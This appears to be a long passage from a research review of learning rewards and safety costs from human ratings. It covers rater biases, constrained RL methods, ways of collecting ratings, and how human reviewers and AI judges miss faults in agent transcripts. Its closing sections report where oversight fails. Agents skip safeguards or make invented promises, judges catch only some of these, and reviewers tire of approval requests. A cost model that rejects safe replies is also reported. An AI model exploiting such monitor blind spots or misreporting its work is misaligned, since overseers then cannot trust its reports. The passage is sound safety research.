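In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that in tasks with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still lead the algorithm to a badly wrong reward. But their proof alters the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the dataset, which they think is unlikely in practice. They also prove that under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition roughly requires that raising the reward for chocolate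 never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Small model errors also did little harm in their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a lunar-landing game.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, so they use a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that if an algorithm assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the learned reward is not guaranteed to stay within 0.5 of the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of how actions change the world. But misjudging how consistently a person chooses does no harm in the standard model.

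These results show what can go wrong for some reward functions, not that it usually will. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards in advance might avoid some of the worst cases. Whether small errors matter is hardly relevant for peak-end raters, though, because modelling them as adding up rewards is already a large error.

Recent work on comparisons is also mixed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four replies in which people's choices lean towards one pair, but the best-fitting reward gives that pair a lower average than the other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers raters who depart slightly from the logistic curve in the worst possible way. With randomly chosen pairs, the share of comparisons that help to separate two neighbouring items in a ranking can fall to 4/n for n items, or 4% for 100 items. More encouragingly, *Preference-Based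 Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that when an algorithm has a slightly wrong picture of the hidden state of the world, the bias shrinks roughly with the square root of that error. Cutting the error to a quarter would therefore roughly halve the bias.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, so they chose a nearby reward over a better one that was farther away. An algorithm that assumed long-range planning inferred that the two rewards were almost equally good. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which an algorithm is so wrong about the options a person had that it learns the opposite of what they want.

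A wrong reward can slow training even if it still ranks the safe action first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that when a bad output gets a middling reward, the policy can stall near it on the way to a better one. A car whose learned penalty for a close pass is too small might pass pedestrians closely for a long time in training before it learns to slow down.

Greater capability may make these errors more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect reward for outcomes in a complex environment. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe, and limiting its capability by the right amount gives good results. The theorems concern extreme cases, but a milder version of the problem could arise with the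 peak-end rewards learned from long dangers. Under those rewards, an agent would crawl for at most 5.5 seconds to avoid one dangerous second, although the felt values justify 8.8. A skilled driver following them would find and take many chances to save seven seconds by tailgating for one, chances a poor driver might never notice.

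## What happens when safety costs are learned from labels on whole trajectories

So far, a single learned reward has covered both progress and danger, so an error in the penalty changed how much speed the agent would give up to avoid a second of danger. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a separate cost and limits its total, so progress and danger don't need to be on the same scale. Someone still has to supply the cost, and three recent methods learn it mainly from labels on long stretches of behaviour.

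### How an agent learns to respect a limit

The usual approach gives danger a price, λ, and trains the agent to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The Lagrangian method penalizes cost with a weight that rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the average is below the limit, though the weight never drops below zero.

Suppose racing past the pedestrian has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average cost of 0.1 per drive. The reward counts only progress, so racing earns 0.8 more than slowing down. The penalty per unit of cost starts at zero, so the agent races every time and the penalty rises. Once it passes 0.8, slowing down scores higher, the cost drops to zero and the penalty falls again. Training tends to swing around this point. The policy with the highest reward within the limit races past one pedestrian in ten.

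An agent will therefore use up its allowance if taking risks earns reward, so the size of the learned cost matters. If the algorithm learns a cost of 0.5 for racing and the limit stays at 0.1, the agent can race past one pedestrian in five. If the algorithm also learns the limit and makes it half as large, the two errors cancel. They don't cancel, however, if the algorithm underestimates the cost of one kind of danger but not another.

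### Copying one label to every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced a method called RLSF. A rater watches a trajectory, which the algorithm divides into segments that can be as short as one step or as long as the whole trajectory. The rater must label a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. The designer sets the limit in advance.

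RLSF copies a segment's label to every step in it and trains a network to predict the label from the state and action. Any step the network predicts is more likely to be unsafe than safe gets a cost of 1, and the rest get 0. Chirra and colleagues also tried the more obvious model, which multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe to get the probability that the segment is safe. But a product of hundreds of such numbers is close to zero, and the gradients quickly exploded or vanished during training.

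Many of the copied labels are wrong, because a rejected drive is mostly ordinary driving. Suppose a rater labels 100 ten-second drives, and 40 of them contain one second of racing past a pedestrian. All 40 of those seconds are in rejected drives, so racing past gets a cost of 1. Clear road takes up 600 seconds of accepted drives and 360 seconds of rejected ones, so 62.5% of its labels are "safe" and it correctly gets a cost of 0. But if 60 of the drives contain a dangerous second, only 43% of the clear-road labels are "safe", and the algorithm gives clear road a cost of 1 too.

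With enough correct labels, the method can overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it, because an unsafe step never appears in an accepted segment. An agent that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too, but the agent may be far too cautious. Overestimates can also persist, since an agent that avoids a harmless situation stops collecting the evidence that would correct the learned cost.

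Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on eleven simulated tasks, using a script to generate labels from the true cost. In seven tasks, each label covered a whole trajectory of 500 or 1,000 steps, and RLSF needed between about 650 and 4,200 labelled trajectories. Across all eleven tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best agent trained on the true cost in seven.

The other four tasks are more relevant to momentary dangers. A robot has to reach a goal or push a block without hitting obstacles, and each contact is very brief. Chirra and colleagues switched to labelling every step in these tasks, because longer segments led to much larger overestimates of the cost. One task required labels for about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million steps, which no human rater could provide. They also labelled every step in their driving simulator, since an untrained car drove so badly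 that every long segment would have been unsafe. Even with a label for every step, one robot slightly exceeded its cost limit of 40, with a cost of 41.25.

Li and colleagues later ran RLSF on a similar obstacle task with labels on long segments. The learned cost averaged about 90, while the true cost was 8, below the limit of 20. The agent's return was 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent that was given the true cost.

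### Violations that cannot be undone

TraCeS keeps the product that RLSF gave up. Low and colleagues train a network with a memory, which reads a trajectory one step at a time and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to any point is the predicted chance that the trajectory has not yet broken the rater's limit. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor:

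cost of a step = −ln(factor)

Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the factors, but it is much more stable numerically. Low and colleagues also cap the cost of any one step at 7.

Suppose the network gives the close call in the fast drive a factor of 0.3 and every other second a factor of 1. The predicted chance of acceptance is 1 for three seconds, falls to 0.3 at the fourth and stays there. The close call has a cost of −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and every other second has a cost of 0.

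The designer chooses how often the agent's trajectories should be acceptable, which is 90% of the time in most of the experiments. This gives a cost limit of −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the agent can race past the pedestrian in at most 0.105 / 1.20, or about 9%, of its drives. A 90% acceptance rate would allow 14%, because each race lowers the chance of acceptance by 0.7. The cost limit is stricter because the average of the logarithms of the acceptance probabilities can't exceed the logarithm of their average. An agent that stays within the limit therefore also meets the 90% target, provided the network's predictions are right.

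TraCeS doesn't require the true cost or the limit, but it assumes that a violation is final. Since no factor can exceed 1, nothing the agent does later can raise the predicted chance of acceptance.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks. A trajectory became unacceptable once it had more than 25 unsafe steps, such as steps over a speed limit or outside a boundary. TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 in all twelve tasks. A simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and the limit did so in five. The table shows some of the results, with average cost first and return in brackets.

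| Task | RLSF, limit known | Simpler method, limit unknown | TraCeS, limit unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car circling within boundaries | 33.8 (14.3) | 28.2 (18.0) | 11.3 (17.4) |
| Hopper | 20.4 (1,578) | 284.2 (1,620) | 17.1 (1,611) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 (2,469) | 99.7 (2,624) | 22.4 (2,373) |
| Ant | 5.8 (2,221) | 20.3 (3,097) | 19.5 (2,885) |
| Walker2d | 0.3 (2,798) | 16.7 (2,491) | 24.1 (2,211) |

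TraCeS was the only method to stay within the limit on the car task, but on Walker2d the other two methods were safer and had higher returns. The simpler method also had a higher return on Ant while staying within the limit.

TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, but most had many labels each. The simulator labelled the trajectory so far every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks, so a 1,000-step run had 50 labels. These narrow down when the violation happened. With 5,000 trajectories and only one label at the end of each, TraCeS exceeded the cost limit in two of the four tasks tested. On HalfCheetah its cost was 50.8, about twice the limit.

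#### Wrong labels and human labels

Low and colleagues reversed some of the labels at random to test how well the method tolerates mistakes. With 1,000 labelled trajectories and 10% of labels wrong, cost stayed within the limit on three of the four tasks. The exception was Hopper, where cost had already risen from 18.0 to 33.9 with only 5% of labels wrong. With 20% wrong, Hopper's cost reached 49.0 and two other tasks went slightly over the limit. Random errors are easier to deal with than a steady outcome bias because they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate.

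The one test with human labels was small. A person watched the simulated HalfCheetah robot for 150 steps and marked whether it fell over. Each method learned from 100 labelled trajectories in each of three training runs, with no other reward. The annotator then judged ten new attempts from each run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 attempts with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the simpler method, but the results varied a lot between runs.

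The study shows that TraCeS can learn from a person's labels when the violation is as obvious as a fall. Recognising a fall takes no judgement about risk, so the study provides little evidence about how the method would handle near misses.

### Rare large costs and the dead zone

Li and colleagues argue that a cost learned from comparisons is too low when a few trajectories are much worse than the rest. A robot that hits one obstacle may end up where it soon hits others, so trajectory costs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the total is usually small but occasionally huge.

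For example, suppose nine drives cost 1 each, the tenth costs 100, and the limit on the average is 5. The true average is 10.9, so the driving is unsafe. A model that gives the tenth drive a cost of 10 still ranks it last and predicts with 99.99% confidence that raters will prefer any of the others. Training on comparisons therefore does very little to raise that cost to 100. But the learned average is only 1.9, so the agent appears to be well within its limit.

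Their method, PbCRL, uses both comparisons and labels of "safe" or "unsafe". As described earlier, it places the safety threshold at a total cost of zero. Its main addition is a margin above zero called the *dead zone*, δ, which changes the formula for unsafe trajectories:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost − δ))

Suppose an unsafe drive has a learned cost of 0.5. Without a margin, the model gives the "unsafe" label a probability of 62%, and the gradient pushing the cost up is 0.38. With a margin of δ = 1, the probability is only 38%, so the gradient is 0.62. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, every unsafe trajectory has a higher cost after each training step with the margin than without it. The sizes of the costs may still be wrong, because the labels don't distinguish a drive that costs 100 from one that costs 10.

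On an obstacle task with a limit of 20, the average cost fell from 28.1 with no margin to 18.5 with a margin of δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. Li and colleagues start with a fixed margin, then adjust it during training until the model predicts violations about as often as they occur in newly labelled trajectories.

They compared PbCRL with a plain comparison model on six robot tasks. A simulator answered 20,000 queries per task using the true costs.

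| Task | Limit | Cost with plain comparisons | Cost with PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Pushing a block | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Pressing buttons | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

PbCRL stayed within every limit, while the plain model did so only on Walker2d, where it also earned a higher return than PbCRL (2,807 against 2,659). When Li and colleagues set a limit of 20 for all six tasks, PbCRL slightly exceeded it on two.

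Evidence is mixed on whether PbCRL works by recovering the heavy tail. On the three obstacle tasks, the distribution of its learned costs was much closer to the true one than the plain model's was. In a driving task with a blocked road, the two models were almost equally far from the true distribution (5.9 and 6.0 on the measure used), yet only PbCRL stayed within the limit. The margin may have helped there simply by making the car drive more cautiously. PbCRL also lost its advantage on the goal task when 30% of the preference labels were wrong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes consistent feedback.

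### Raters who forgive or lose track of time

RLSF assumes that one unsafe step is enough to reject a segment. TraCeS assumes that a rejected trajectory stays rejected. PbCRL assumes that the rater adds up the costs and compares the total with a limit. The simulated raters followed these rules exactly, so the experiments don't show what happens when people judge in other ways. The consequences below are inferences from the earlier rater models.

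The fast drive shows which raters would treat a violation as final. Each row gives a rater's score for the drive so far.

| How the rater judges | After second 3 | After second 4 | After second 5 | After second 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst moment only | 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Total regret, with a minus sign | 0 | −9.2 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| Peak-end | 1 | −6 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Total felt value | 3 | −3 | −2 | 3 |

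The first two raters fit TraCeS well because their scores can never recover. But a regret rater may also penalise harmless crawling, so the question has to be about safety alone. The other two raters' scores improve after the close call, which TraCeS can't represent.

Suppose a peak-end rater accepts any drive with a score above −3 and gives a verdict after every second. The rater rejects the fast drive at second 4, then accepts it at each of the next six seconds. TraCeS fits these verdicts best by predicting a constant 6/7 chance of acceptance from second 4 onward, so the close call gets a cost of −ln(6/7) = 0.154. Under the usual cost limit of 0.105, the agent could race past the pedestrian in 68% of its drives. If the rater had kept rejecting the drive after the close call, the cost could have risen to the cap of 7, and the agent could have raced in only 1.5% of its drives. If the rater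 gives only one verdict, at the end, they accept the drive and the close call gets a cost of zero.

RLSF fails more abruptly. If raters accept more than half of the drives in which the car races past a pedestrian, RLSF treats that second as safe and sets its cost to zero. Raters with a strong outcome bias could easily cause this, since nine in ten of these passes end without a collision. RLSF is guaranteed never to underestimate danger only if raters reject every segment that contains it.

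Duration neglect causes a different problem. Suppose a car tailgates for 30 seconds, with a felt value of −2 each second, and then returns to normal driving at +1. The peak-end score is −0.5, so the same rater accepts the drive. They would reject a drive with a single frightening second at the end, which scores −6, although its total discomfort is a tenth as large. If raters kept accepting tailgating, RLSF and TraCeS would both learn that it is safe. As before, the rater's judgment could be a bias or could reflect what they value, but a designer who wanted to limit total exposure to risk wouldn't get that from these labels.

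PbCRL would have trouble with this rater too. It scores a trajectory by adding up costs that depend only on the current state and action, so peak-end ratings would lead it to underestimate the cost per second of long dangers, as they do with a learned reward. The heavy tail would also be harder to recover. In the obstacle tasks, the cost is the number of collisions, and the simulator always ranked a run with ten collisions below a run with one. A person who neglects duration might rate the two runs about equally, and then the comparisons would not show that some runs are ten times worse.

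### Cost models for language models

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a similar arrangement for language models. One model scores how helpful a reply is and another scores how harmful it is. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. As in PbCRL, the harm model learns from both comparisons and labels, and zero separates harmless replies from harmful ones.

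Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, one reply is very safe, with a cost of −0.9, and another is safe but slightly less so. The second reply's label pushes its cost below zero, while each comparison with the safer reply pushes it up. Five replies have five labels but ten pairs, so there are two comparisons for every label. The two balance when the second reply's cost is about +0.1, which is in the unsafe range despite its label.

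The arithmetic is right, but the example is contrived. It assumes all ten comparisons are between the two safe replies, and it fixes the safer reply's cost at −0.9. If training could lower that cost to −10, the second reply could have a cost of −5 and satisfy both the label and the comparisons with over 99% probability. The problem arises only if something keeps the costs from spreading out, such as limited training or a network that can't separate the two replies.

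Pandit and colleagues instead trained a cost model on 2,500 replies labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. Human experts then checked the judgments of this model and Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF language model. The label-based model judged 786 replies safe, and the experts agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model judged only 94 safe, and the experts agreed on 86. Both models were right about 91% of the time when they called a reply safe, but Safe RLHF's model rejected hundreds of safe replies. Training on comparisons may not be the cause, because the two models also had different training data. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal.

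Li and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which comparisons make dangerous behaviour look too safe. The two findings are compatible, because comparisons don't fix where the safety threshold lies, and a model can misplace it in either direction. Li and colleagues also tried their dead zone on a small language model with the Safe RLHF data. An automated judge gave the model's replies a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and helpfulness also rose slightly.

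## Can the way ratings are collected remove the mismatch?

The methods so far take people's ratings as given and try to interpret them correctly. Designers can also change how they collect ratings, either by getting people to judge in the way the algorithm assumes or by asking for smaller judgements that leave less to interpret.

### Steering raters towards a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people who compared clips from the delivery game, and tested each against an unsteered control group.

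In one experiment, raters saw each clip's total reward or its regret. Nobody told them to use the number, and they answered a neutral question, "Which shows better behavior?" In another, raters learned to work out one of these quantities, practised on 18 pairs of clips and then rated 50 new pairs. Raters in a follow-up had the same lessons but then rated clips from a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards.

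The third approach changed only the question raters saw. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Other raters saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should lead them to judge more by total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should lead them to judge more by regret.

The last experiment used the version of the game with random tunnels. The researchers asked the decision-making question again and also tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they hoped would steer people towards the change in expected return.

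The table shows how often raters chose the clip that the target model ranks higher.

| Steering | Target | Steered raters | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Total reward | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Total reward | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Total reward | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
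| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Total reward | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

The six rises of more than six points were statistically significant, and the other four changes were not. But the tests treated every choice as a separate observation, and in all but the first experiment each group's choices came from only nine or ten people.

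Showing raters the numbers had a large effect, but it requires already knowing the reward, and then there is no need to collect ratings. Training is more practical. The trained groups also saw a question that named their quantity, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the lessons may not explain the whole effect. Regret training did not carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that it tired people. Raters trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on total reward, and were less confident that they could work out their quantity, although they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). They also had less room to improve, because untrained raters were already closer to regret than to total reward.

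Ratings that fit the target model better didn't always lead to a better reward. Training people to judge by total reward (partial return) raised the match between their choices and that model by 22 points, but the algorithm that assumed partial return did worse with their ratings than with the control group's. The ratings lacked the specially selected pairs that partial return needs, and adding 50 artificial pairs improved the results. In the new game, training people to judge by regret didn't change how well their choices matched regret, but those choices produced near-optimal agents more often than the control group's did.

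The tunnel experiment is the most relevant to near misses because it was the only one in which a bad decision could turn out well by luck. In that experiment, asking people about decision-making did not bring their choices closer to the regret model. Asking where they would prefer to start did, according to a test of how probable the model made their choices, even though that question was aimed at something else. A designer who rewords a question should therefore check how the new wording affects people's choices.

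Making ratings fit the algorithm can also be the wrong goal. If raters judged only immediate outcomes, their ratings would suit most existing algorithms, but the raters would prefer the fast drive past the pedestrian, and the agent would learn no penalty for the close call. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of ratings for different models, because each set can provide information that the others miss. Raters could say which of the two drives turned out better and which involved better decisions. If they pick the fast drive for the outcome and the slow one for the decisions, the fast drive probably involved a risk that did no harm. This works only if people can ignore luck when they judge the decisions, and the tunnel experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

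### Asking for smaller judgements

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that choosing between two outputs is a very limited way for people to give feedback. If the clips loop, raters still choose between two outputs, and the effect of looping is uncertain. Other formats collect more information about individual moments.

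#### Shorter clips

Shorter clips should reduce both peak-end effects and duration neglect, because the rater has fewer moments to combine. Suppose an algorithm treats the peak-end rater's scores as sums, and one dangerous second falls at a random point in a full-speed clip of T seconds. With the same felt values as before, the learned penalty gives danger (T + 1) / 2 times its proper weight relative to pace. That is 5.5 times for ten-second clips and 1.5 times for two-second clips. With one-second clips the weight is correct, because the only moment is both the peak and the end.

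Covering the same driving in one-second clips takes ten times as many ratings, and raters lose the context. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives an example with a software agent. Reading an internal document is safe, and so is sending an email, but reading a document that contains passwords and then sending an email can leak them. Someone who judges each step separately would approve both. Short clips also don't remove outcome bias, because a rater who sees only the second in which the car passes the pedestrian still sees that the car didn't hit them.

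#### Verdicts along the way

Raters can keep the context if they judge the clip from its start up to each of several checkpoints, as the simulated raters for TraCeS did. Comparing these judgments narrows down when a violation happened and shows whether a rater forgives a close call once the ending is calm. A checkpoint just before the car reaches the pedestrian would also reduce outcome bias, because the rater doesn't yet know the result.

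Asking for a verdict after every second takes ten verdicts per drive. Raters would give fewer verdicts if they were asked for more only after rejecting the whole drive, with each extra verdict halving the stretch left to search. This takes at most four extra verdicts for ten steps and ten for a thousand. But it only works if a rater who rejects a drive at one point would keep rejecting it as it continues. A peak-end rater who has forgiven the close call by the end would accept the whole drive, so the search would never start.

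Early verdicts can also be unfair. A swerve may look reckless until an animal comes into view. People may then stick to their first answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did.

#### Marking the decisive moment

A rater can also mark the moment that decided the rating. This addresses credit assignment, because the algorithm no longer has to spread the penalty over the whole clip, but it doesn't correct the size of the penalty. If a peak-end rater marks the close call in the fast drive, the algorithm can assign the penalty to that moment, yet the score has still fallen by only 3.5 when the felt value fell by 7. A rater who marks one moment may also leave out a second close call.

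Marking a moment in a ten-second clip takes little effort, but people often disagree about which step to mark in a long run. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students who read the same runs of computer-use agents agreed on whether the run had fully succeeded in 89% to 99% of cases, depending on the agent. Agreement was lower in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), where students looked for the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. Two students chose the same step only 40% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38% of cases. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical step in each of 110 long coding runs, and in 24 runs no two people agreed. They had also seen a step proposed by a language model, which may have increased their agreement.

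Some of this disagreement probably comes from the question. A danger can become obvious well after the decision that caused it, so one person might mark the close call and another the moment the driver failed to brake. Instructions should specify which to mark.

### Rating while watching

Raters can also score an agent continuously as it acts. They don't have to remember anything, which should reduce peak-end effects and duration neglect, and they give some of their scores before they know how things turn out. But they have to watch without a break, and they need time to react, so the penalty for a one-second close call may be assigned to the following second.

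Continuous ratings introduce a different distortion, because a rater's standards can change during a session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn three games: bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide and seek. Each person watched each game for five or ten minutes and gave scores between −1 and 1. The same person often gave very different scores to moments that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart.

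Ji and Chen think that people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to reach the goal. This is plausible, but the comparison used only three consecutive images and the agent's actions, not what had happened before. Searching a corner for treasure is useful only the first time, so some of the differences in ratings may be justified.

Their remedy is to compare each score only with others from the same five seconds, when the rater's standards have had little time to change. Each five-second window contains ten scores, which make 45 pairs, and the method treats a pair as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. The researchers used these comparisons to train a separate reward model for each person. For the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, these models produced better agents in all three games than models trained on the raw scores. Across all 50 people,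 they produced slightly worse agents than the raw-score models in the treasure hunt.

Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the results. This method produced the best agents with both groups of raters. In the treasure hunt and hide and seek, these agents beat those trained on an expert-designed reward.

A five-second window suits a brief danger, because the close call can be compared with the ordinary seconds around it. It suits a longer danger less well. During 30 seconds of tailgating, most windows would contain only tailgating, so the comparisons within them couldn't show that it was worse than normal driving. Voting could also cause trouble, because if only a few raters notice a close call, their votes will have little influence even though they are right.

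### Reading long transcripts

Conversations and agent transcripts can run to dozens or hundreds of steps, so reading them takes much longer than watching a short clip. Annotators spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) and 20 to 30 minutes in *Counsel* (2026). At 20 minutes each, the 2,600 trajectories that TraCeS used for its least demanding task would take a person about 870 hours. Even so, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people for evaluation.

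#### What people miss

People can read a transcript and still overlook an important error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, people supervised a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the last study, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster but were no more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

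People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. So asking raters to judge decisions rather than results won't be enough if bad decisions look sensible to them.

Errors that leave no visible trace are especially easy to miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. People were often highly confident while they missed the hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

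Asking for a verdict on every step may not remove the mismatch, because it increases reviewers' workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request for approval uses up attention and makes reviewers more likely to approve the next one without thinking. A reviewer asked to approve 500 actions a day may let through a greater number of dangerous ones than a reviewer asked to approve five.

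Another option is to shorten the text that raters read. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), people who record what a user wants read the latest exchange in full but only a summary of the earlier conversation, which reduces both effort and mistakes. For safety ratings, a summary could leave out the one sentence that should have decided the rating.

It isn't clear which parts of a conversation count most when people judge it as a whole. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) cites work by Gooding and Grefenstette in which early turns disproportionately affected how good an interaction seemed, whereas the peak-end rule gives special weight to the last turn. The procedure in *InterMT* (2025) could help settle this. Its raters score individual turns before they assess the whole conversation, so researchers could use both sets of scores to estimate how much each turn contributed.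 Scoring the turns first might encourage raters to add up those scores, so some raters should give only the overall score.

#### What AI judges miss

Developers increasingly use language models to judge transcripts. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested one on 400 runs of a simulated customer-support agent. A hundred runs were correct and the others each contained one planted fault. In some of the faulty runs, the agent gave an eligible customer a refund without checking eligibility first. This resembles a near miss, since the agent skipped a safeguard and nothing went wrong.

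In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the reply in the correct version. A judge model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the correct versions just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

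The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. Mohammadi also showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply. It still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 cases in which the agent had used the wrong tool. The step-checking judge, however, missed 41 of 50 runs in which the agent ended its reply with an invented promise, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that didn't exist.

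These runs were only about six steps long, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. When a language model controlled the agent, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge caught only 6 of those 13.

Longer runs are harder to judge. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model's score for catching violations early fell from 0.71 on runs of up to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues gave a language model their much longer failed runs and asked it which step caused the failure. It found the exact step in 7.6% of runs when it read everything at once and in 5.3% when it read step by step. A method that collects suspicious steps and then checks whether each error came from an earlier instruction found the exact step in 24.1%.

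Judging step by step is not always better, and it can make a judge either too lenient or too strict. In *iOSWorld* (2026), where agents operated a phone, a judge that looked at steps separately passed 188 criteria that people had marked as failed, compared with 79 for a judge that saw the whole run. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models flagged too many sentences as harmful when they saw each one alone. When they read long passages, they found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as those sentences became rarer, so they may also struggle to detect one unsafe step in a hundred.

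Showing the judge a short window of steps may work better than showing it one step or the whole history. The judge in *StepShield* scored 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 with a window of five steps and 0.55 with the whole history. A five-step window would still miss a leak if the agent read the passwords fifty steps before it sent the email.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives AI judges pairs of conversations, one of which contains a single flawed turn. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Near misses need a similar test, but many current benchmarks would leave them out. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, contains only failed runs, and under its rules annotators ignore any error that the agent later repaired.
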